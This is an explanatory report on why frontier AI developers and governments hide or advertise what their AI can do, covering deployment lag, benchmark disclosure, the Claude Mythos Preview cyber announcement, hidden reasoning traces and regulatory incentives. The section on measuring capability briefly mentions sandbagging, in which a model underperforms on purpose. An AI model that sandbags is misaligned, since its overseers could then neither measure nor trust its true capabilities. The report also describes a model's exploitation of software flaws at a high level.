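# Why AI developers and states hide or advertise what their AI can do

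## What does it mean to hide or show AI capability?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They decide how much outsiders learn about what their systems can do, and when. Governments make a similar decision about the AI they hold for intelligence and military use. A developer that shows a strong system can attract money, staff and customers, but the disclosure can also help a rival catch up or alarm a regulator. Developers often show some capabilities while hiding others. For example, a company may publish test scores for one model while running a stronger one internally without announcing it.

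### What a model can do, and who knows it

A model's capability is the set of tasks it can complete when someone uses it well. The model acquires these abilities in training rather than from engineers coding them line by line, and people discover them by trying. A developer can therefore be wrong about what its own product can do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies may learn what their systems can do, helpful or harmful, mainly by using them and watching early users, because the science of testing is still young.

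A model's measured performance depends heavily on the test setup, including whether it may reason at length, which tools it has, and what software surrounds it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a casual test and in a careful one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small losses compound. If each of nine settings preserves 95% of a model's performance, 63% remains; at 90% each, 39% remains. This arithmetic assumes the settings are independent, which is a simplification. A model might also underperform on purpose, a behavior called sandbagging, which would leave its developer unaware of its full capability.

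Outsiders know even less. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of academic papers that test language models and measured how far each tested model was behind the best one on the market at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure relies on estimated test dates because most papers don't give one. Among the 746 papers that do state a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Even so, about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. The comparison was also with the best publicly available model, so any stronger model that developers were holding back would be further ahead.

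Companies publish only some of the information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to its level in the first index in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index attributes this to the five companies having a reason to avoid a low score but no reason to stand out with a high one.

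### Internal models and deployment lag

An internal model is one that a developer has built and may use itself but has not released. Deployment lag is the time between when a developer first has a capability and when outsiders can see or use it.

Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when only the developing organization can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. The second definition has merit because a released model can be more capable inside the company than outside it. Staff may run it with wider access, or in a "helpful-only" version that lacks the public product's safety filters, as *Risk Reporting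 for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes. Deployment lag applies to capabilities rather than models, so it covers these cases too.

The delay between building a model and making it public is on record in only a few cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. According to Stix and colleagues, it finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had GPT-5 for at least three weeks before release, since the evaluation group METR had access for that long, and OpenAI's own testing may have started earlier. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the internal period has shortened, but GPT-4's six months and GPT-5's three-week minimum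 are weak evidence of a trend. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds three likely cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but gives no durations.

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders should care about models they cannot use, because a company's internal use of AI shapes everything the public later gets. If a company's best model helps design the next one, choices that no outsider can observe set the pace and direction of the products that follow.

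*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this lag in a mathematical model of two competing firms. Each firm picks a speed of development between zero and one, and its rival sees the resulting capability only after a fixed lag *L*. If both firms have agreed to a slower speed *g*, the rate at which safety research advances, a firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With a lag of six months and a *g* of one half, the lead is three months of full-speed work. When the risk of a disaster is in a middle range, both firms keep to the slower speed only if the lag is below a threshold. The paper takes *L* as given, but real developers choose it for each AI model, and their incentives for doing so need explaining.

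### Ways to conceal and ways to advertise

Concealment is any choice that leaves outsiders with a lower or vaguer estimate of a capability than the developer's own, and advertising is any choice that raises or sharpens their estimate. Both terms describe the effect of a choice, whatever its motive. For example, OpenAI says it spent the six months before GPT-4's release on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, but outsiders knew no more during that time than if OpenAI had been protecting a lead over competitors.

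The simplest way for a developer to hide a capability is to say nothing about it. A developer can also delay publication, sometimes for good reason. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies first tell regulators and auditors how their internal models relate to their public ones, then tell everyone else after a short delay. Another option is to restrict the release, either by giving the model to a few selected users or by giving everyone a weaker version. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

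Understatement is harder to catch. A developer could report a true score from a run without tools or extended reasoning and leave out the higher score from a run with them. Readers are used to missing details like these. Of the academic papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21% stated whether reasoning was on or off.

Finally, a developer can decline to run a test and then truthfully say it has no results to report. Serious tests are expensive, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer wanted to avoid a result or save money. Charnock and colleagues want regular scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure skill at AI research and at programming, but they acknowledge that both take a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably.

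There are also stronger and weaker ways to advertise a capability. Release is the strongest, since anyone can then try the model. A benchmark score measures performance on a standard test. In a demonstration, the developer picks the task and the audience sees the attempt that worked. Experts can check a published result, such as a mathematical proof, without access to the model that produced it. The weakest form is a claim alone, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence.

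A single act can both advertise and hide capability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published detailed benchmark results for it, but withheld the model from general sale. Outsiders learned roughly how strong the model was, but most could not examine it, copy it or find out what else it could do. Selling a distilled model also shows some capability and hides the rest, but in this case customers may mistake the product for the company's best model.

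### Verifiable evidence and cheap talk

In 2005 and 2006, some eBay sellers promised to give part of the sale price to charity. Buyers could verify some of these promises but not others. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) reports that listings with an unverifiable promise were less likely to sell, although they fetched higher prices when they did. The effect on sales was concentrated in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when both kinds of charity listing multiplied and cautious buyers could choose verifiable ones instead. Their caution was reasonable, since sellers whose promises couldn't be verified had lower quality ratings.

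A promise that the buyer can check is what economists would call verifiable evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot fake. Cheap talk is a claim that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can check. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk is sometimes credible but does not generally work. The *New Palgrave* dictionary's entry on cheap talk gives the standard result that the more biased an expert is, the less a listener can learn from the expert's bare word. The listener does better by consulting further experts or writing a contract.

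A frontier developer's bias depends on its audience, because it gains by sounding strong to investors but may gain by sounding harmless to a regulator. Some of the more skeptical researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate.

Much of what developers publish falls between the two categories. Nobody outside can rerun a benchmark on an unreleased model, so readers have to take the developer's word for the score. But if the model comes out later, users will notice a large lie. When speakers can lie but face a penalty for it, economic theory predicts that they will exaggerate and listeners will discount what they say. Early access for an outside evaluator, such as METR's three weeks with GPT-5, moves a claim closer to evidence.

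Even accurate evidence can mislead when someone shows only part of it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) examines which facts sellers hold back when they use verifiable information to influence buyers. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) see the same pattern in AI, where a supplier can highlight the benchmarks on which a product does well and say little about its limits.

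### The audiences

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from frontier developers and universities, and asked whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal was that rivals would benefit from a release (12 interviews), followed by scarce computing power (10), because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. The most common reasons for release were the need for revenue and investment (10) and the expectation that governments would step in (7). The sample is small and self-selected, drawn from 182 invitations. The question was also only about release, and a developer can prove a capability to someone without releasing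 the model.

Evidence that an AI system performs well doesn't always persuade customers to use it. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, disclosure helped people choose among AI systems more than it persuaded them to use one. Participants repeatedly chose between making a decision themselves and delegating it to one of ten systems. When they could see only each system's accuracy and not the quality of its data, they still avoided bad systems at high rates. When they could see both, they also avoided bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

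| Audience | What the discloser may gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Capital, a higher valuation | Expectations it then has to meet |
| Recruits | Researchers who want to work with the best models | Staff who later take what they know to a rival |
| Customers | Revenue, uses the developer had not thought of | Less computing power for research; distillation by buyers |
| Rivals | Discouragement, or restraint in return | Imitation and a faster race |
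| Its own government | Trust, contracts, help with energy and security | Regulation, limits on release, a takeover |
| Foreign governments | Market access, partnerships | Espionage, a competing national program |
| The public | Reputation, trust | Alarm and political pressure |

A developer can sometimes share information with only one of the audiences in this table. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators, or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. The researchers who took part in Field and colleagues' study understood "internal" to mean withheld from the market, but not necessarily from government agencies. Developers can't limit press releases or public benchmark scores to one audience.

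### Why states face a different choice

A government with an advanced AI system would disclose it mostly to deter adversaries. It does not need to earn revenue from the system or impress investors, and it has no product launch that would reveal it. Disclosure may prevent an attack, but only if the adversary hears about the capability and believes it is real. Unsupported claims are especially unconvincing here because every government would like its enemies to overrate its capabilities.

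A clandestine capability is one that loses effectiveness when an adversary knows of it, so showing evidence of it can destroy it. For example, a program that enters an enemy's network through an unknown software flaw stops working once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw. Stix and colleagues cite a comparison between the first holders of advanced AI and wartime codebreakers, who drew a decisive advantage from something that very few people understood. If the codebreakers had revealed what they could do, the other side would have changed its codes.

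Companies face a milder version of this problem when a rival copies what they reveal, but a copied product still works and still sells. This is one reason to be careful about applying results about firms to states. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the model describes firms that lose profit when a rival pulls ahead. A government that fears for its security may value a hidden lead very differently.

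## What do developers gain by showing what their AI can do?

Developers that show they have a strong model mainly gain money, staff, customers and political influence. These gains do not all require the same kind of proof.

### Investors' money

Frontier developers pay for chips and training long before a new model earns anything. Their investors have to judge products that do not exist yet, and current models are one of the best guides they have. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

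Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November it sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, raised in June. The underwriters bought another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion. The company began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion.

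Investors also had sales figures to go on, so displays of capability did not earn all of this. Anthropic's annualized revenue was close to $47 billion in May, about 47 times its level in early 2025. But $965 billion was roughly 20 times that revenue, a price that makes sense only for a buyer who expects much more growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the registration statement that Anthropic had to file before the sale and finds that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

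### Researchers

Strong results attract people who want to work with the best models, and a rising valuation makes employees' shares worth more. There are few figures on this because companies rarely publish which offers candidates turned down, but there are anecdotes. According to a June 2026 headline in Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they rejected them.

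Highly capable AI can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Publicity did not cause his departure, since staff see new models before the public does. But applicants who share his fears may see a record score as a reason to stay away.

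### Customers

A developer that is ahead of its competitors has reason to show what its model can do and sell it quickly, because the lead may not last long. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would match its strongest model within 6 to 12 months.

Capability is only part of what wins customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's strong position in June largely to its early focus on businesses. Revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous three months, which was slow growth by the company's standards. Mowshowitz puts this down partly to model quality, saying that customers disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra didn't come out until September, so it can explain only part of the quarter, and some observers blamed a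 seasonal dip.

### Influence over government

Officials want to hear from companies whose systems they may have to regulate, buy or defend against. In early 2026 Anthropic was on bad terms with the US government. It had refused to remove safeguards from its models, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* recounts. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. After Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking skills in April, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House to discuss it. He returned in late September with other AI executives for a meeting and press briefing with Trump.

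Anthropic's access did not give it control over policy. In June the government used export controls to make the company suspend all access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Developers also lobby for policies that don't match their public message. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* pairs this with a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Such audits would have helped outsiders check developers' claims about their models.

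### Proofs and benchmark records

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The announcement advertised a model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released days earlier and was now selling.

An AI model's proof of a famous unsolved problem is close to an ideal advertisement, because experts can check it without the model and other people can judge from the problem's fame how hard it was. There was no known solution for the model to memorize, and the proof reveals little about how to build such a model. But the developer chooses which successes to publish, and readers of a proof don't learn how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempt cost or how much people helped.

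Developers also care about being first. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives this example and models how a warning about danger can also spur competitors.

Benchmark scores are easier to produce and easier to misread. The security company Irregular runs a test called CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to complete a whole cyberattack. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it reported a score of 36.7%, against 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta reported 0% for its Muse Spark model in a safety report, where a zero is reassuring. A high score on a test of dangerous skills can attract customers and worry regulators, so it matters where a developer publishes it.

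### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview when a draft blog post leaked because Anthropic had misconfigured its publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of upcoming models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model officially. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that maintainers had already repaired:

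- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing the problem
- several flaws in the Linux kernel that the model combined to take an ordinary user to full control of a machine

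Anthropic withheld the model from general sale, along with the details of flaws that attackers could still exploit. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document describing the flaw. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash or write a different document that produces the same hash. Once the maintainers fix a flaw, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had the description in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaw is. Even afterwards, the hash does not show how much people helped the model find the flaw.

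Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the bank JPMorganChase, got access at launch, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations.

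Ding records that Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Altman had an interest in saying so, and his own company had been running a restricted program for cybersecurity users since February. Other skeptics objected that they could not test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who found the claims overhyped because the role of humans and the test conditions were unclear. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whose own video on Mythos had been criticized as alarmist, said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

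The timing fits Altman's reading. Seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic raised money at a $965 billion valuation. On June 1 it submitted a draft registration statement for its public offering, and the next day it expanded access to the model. But Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that it would probably have raised money that spring anyway.

Outside tests are better evidence than a developer's own claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for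 setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, though Anthropic had announced them together. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

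The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for much more searching, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, although its main advantage in finding flaws might be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Anthropic's claim of a leap is therefore well supported for exploiting flaws but only partly for finding them.

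### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Altman's charge is one version of a wider argument. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to sell something immensely powerful, and that a technology able to end civilization fits that description. On this view, a warning can be true and sincere and still be good for business. Anthropic used the theme in a July commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

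Alexander rejects the idea that the warnings are a corporate plot to promote products, distract from present harms or win regulation that shuts out smaller companies. He points out that independent experts are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Company leaders also held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. And several people have given up a lot to leave AI companies and warn about the danger.

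This is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to raise money. It doesn't address Serazio's claim that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Settling that would require measuring how investors and customers respond to warnings. A sincere company can also choose which dangers to publicize, and a warning about hacking skill makes the product look better than a warning about unreliable answers does.

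### What limits exaggeration

Outside testers with access to a model can catch inflated claims about it, and so can customers once the model is on sale. In April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement, Fortune reported a user backlash over the performance of Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Rivals also watch each other. That same month, OpenAI's revenue chief accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue projections.

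Securities law also penalizes developers that mislead investors. The main US antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead by omission. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule. A developer may therefore be able to say nothing about a stronger internal model. Vague optimism is usually safe too, but a developer takes a legal risk if it tells investors that its public model is the best it has.

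The law is stricter for the registration statement in a public offering. Investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

US authorities have brought cases over AI washing, the practice of making inflated claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false statements about their use of AI, and they paid $400,000 in total. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad were completing them by hand. These are easier cases than one against a frontier developer that exaggerates what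 a real and powerful model can do.

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 shows how a developer writes when it faces this liability. Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions these risks only briefly in the filing and plays down the danger compared with its other public statements. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors.

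If talk of extinction attracted investors, we might expect Anthropic to have emphasized it in the filing. That it didn't counts somewhat against the marketing theory, but lawyers shape such filings. Companies list risks at length because a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told. Playing down a risk is also dangerous, because investors can compare the filing with what employees have said publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

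### Public proof and private demonstrations

In a private funding round, a developer can let professional investors try an internal model and read the company's accounts under a confidentiality agreement, so they do not need public proof. A public offering reaches people who get no such demonstration. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for individual investors, as Revell reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026), and these investors had to rely on the filing, the press and their own experience of Claude.

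Large customers can also test a model in private. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew about the project. Millions of ordinary customers can't do this, so revenue from them depends on release. A company can recruit partly in private by showing finalists its unreleased work, but it needs a public reputation to attract applicants.

Private briefings may be the best way to reach officials, since a developer can show them a dangerous skill without informing its rivals. Altman privately proposed a government stake in AI companies to administration officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own plan. Passing a law usually takes wider support, so a developer that wants one has to persuade people who will never attend a briefing.

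Secrecy would therefore hurt fundraising less than it would hurt sales, at least while a company stays private. But investors also look at revenue, so a developer that hides its best model still needs a weaker one that customers will pay for.

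## What do developers gain by hiding progress from rivals, regulators and the public?

Secrecy reduces a developer's sales and makes recruiting harder, so developers must gain something from it. Hiding progress can keep rivals from copying it, regulators from imposing duties because of it, and the public from turning against the company. Developers have said openly that they hide technical details from competitors, but explanations of why they withhold information from regulators and the public are mostly outsiders' guesses.

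### Why copying is cheaper than discovery

A rival that reads about a working method can skip the failed attempts that came before it. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are nine plausible ways to train a model for some task, only one works, and each costs $20 million to try. A developer searching on its own would need five tries on average, at a cost of $100 million, while a rival that has read about the method would need one, at a cost of $20 million.

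News that a developer has succeeded can also help a rival, even without technical details. Suppose the ability is worth $300 million, and the rival thinks there is a one in four chance that any of the nine approaches works. The rival would then lose $85 million on average by searching, because three times out of four it would spend $180 million and find nothing. Once it hears that somebody has succeeded, it can expect to gain $200 million on average from the same search.

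In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written when most leading AI groups still published freely, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a trade-off between keeping a lead over rivals and attracting researchers. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so an inventor who publishes one still has a head start, and even a short one can be profitable. Secrecy lengthens the head start. But researchers like to publish because papers build their reputations, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to the ablest young researchers, whom every developer wants to hire.

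Bostrom's main concern was the end of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so the leaders are closer together. A leader that needs six more months to make its system safe might then have to give up its lead. Secrecy about methods could therefore give the leader time for safety work, although nothing obliges it to use the time that way. Bostrom treats openness about capabilities separately, because it helps society prepare (and might help a government decide when to take over a project) without revealing the methods. He grants that this openness could still intensify the race.

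Bostrom also considers a developer that starts open and closes later. But a developer free to close at any time has not credibly promised to share anything. OpenAI took roughly this path. It made openness part of its identity when it was founded in 2015, but its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, but how much each one counted is not on record.

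### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, relying on seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder (extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). According to the story, the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today.

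Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. Withholding innovations makes copying harder, while hiding poor results protects DeepMind's reputation. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which neither motive explains well. The evidence for DeepMind's rules on sharing research is fairly good, since several insiders described them. The same insiders are the source for the motives, but they may not have been present when managers made the decisions.

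Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubts that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily as it did before (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors by July 2026, according to a Financial Times report that PYMNTS summarizes in *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The reassignments didn't change publication rules, but a laboratory that does less open-ended science has less to publish.

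### Hidden reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the trace and kept the raw version private. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the need to monitor the model. The monitoring argument is that a developer learns more from a trace if it hasn't trained the model to tidy it up for readers, but such a trace may be unfit to show.

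Hiding a model's reasoning traces makes it harder for competitors to copy the model. A trace shows how the model reached its answer, so it is more useful than the answer alone for distillation, which is training one model on another's output. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own model, R1, by training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. US developers have since accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

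OpenAI became slightly more open after R1, which showed users its full reasoning trace. In February 2025 OpenAI began to display more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. Other American developers later began to show less. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same month, but with Claude 4 in May it switched to summarizing longer traces. Google also replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries in May.

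Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw on the long experience of computer security to assess this kind of secrecy. They say that hiding how a system works slows attackers down but is risky as the main defense, because the flaws remain and fewer outsiders can report them. This objection applies more to developers that cite safety as their reason for hiding how a model works than to those guarding a lead, which only want to slow rivals down.

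### Regulators and the political cost hypothesis

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers understate their capabilities to regulators, but accounting researchers have studied a similar temptation for decades. In 1978 Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman proposed that high profits attract taxes, regulation and antitrust cases, so companies under political scrutiny prefer accounting that makes them look less profitable. This became known as the political cost hypothesis. They examined what companies told the US accounting standard-setter about a plan to adjust accounts for inflation. Among companies whose reported profits would fall under the plan, larger ones were more likely to support it.

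In 1991, Jennifer Jones tested whether companies made their profits look worse when doing so could help them win protection from imports. US industries hurt by imports can ask for tariffs or quotas, and the International Trade Commission, which investigates, treats low profits as one sign of injury. Jones studied 23 companies from five industries, including carmakers and shoemakers. To distinguish bad years from years that managers had made to look bad, she focused on accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid that year. Accruals include depreciation and allowances for customers who may not pay, and managers have some freedom over these estimates.

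For each company, Jones used earlier years to estimate what its accruals would normally be:

normal accruals = *a* + *b* × (change in revenue) + *c* × (property, plant and equipment)

She divided every term by the company's total assets a year earlier, so that size would not distort the result. She measured managers' discretion as the difference between actual and predicted accruals. It was significantly negative in the year the commission completed its investigation, meaning that companies reported less profit than would be expected from their sales and equipment. Few people had a reason to object, because shareholders, lenders and workers all stood to gain from protection. The commission did not correct for managers' accounting choices.

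The companies in Jones's study wanted a favor, whereas an AI developer would be trying to avoid a burden. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* covers a closer case, in which companies reported lower accruals in the years they were under antitrust investigation. Matched companies not under investigation showed no such change.

Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017) later found, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, that companies seeking tariffs on cheap imports also understated their earnings. The companies did so more when the accounts directly affected the size of the tariff, and less when many companies had joined the petition and each could rely on the others to understate theirs. An AI developer can't rely on others in this way if its own test score triggers its duties. But companies that were raising money understated less, and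 the researchers add in an article for the Smith School of Business that private companies, which have no share price to protect, understated more.

Frontier developers raise money almost constantly, and Anthropic now has a share price, which suggests they would be unlikely to understate what their AI can do. But the analogy with profit is imperfect, because investors and officials both see the same profit figure. Capability has many dimensions, so a developer can boast about programming to customers while reporting low scores on a test of biological weapons knowledge to a regulator. If developers understate anything, it is likely to be the dangerous skills that few customers pay for.

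The analogy also fails because AI capabilities are measured less consistently than company finances. Auditors check company accounts, and Jones could work out what was normal from years of comparable figures. AI developers choose many of their own tests and change them often. A similar study of AI would need independent testers to run the same dangerous-skill tests on many models, then check whether developers' own scores were lower, especially when those scores fell just below the level at which duties begin.

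### Test results that trigger duties

Several developers have safety policies that require them to add security, restrict a model or delay its release if it scores high on a test of dangerous skills. Some laws now require reports as well. A developer bound by such rules benefits from a low score, even if it believes in the policy. For example, it may stop testing once a result is reassuring, without anyone intending to deceive.

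Some public decisions have gone against this incentive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risk with its ChatGPT agent that July. These decisions burdened the companies, but they also advertised a strong model and a careful company, so they are weaker evidence of candor than they appear.

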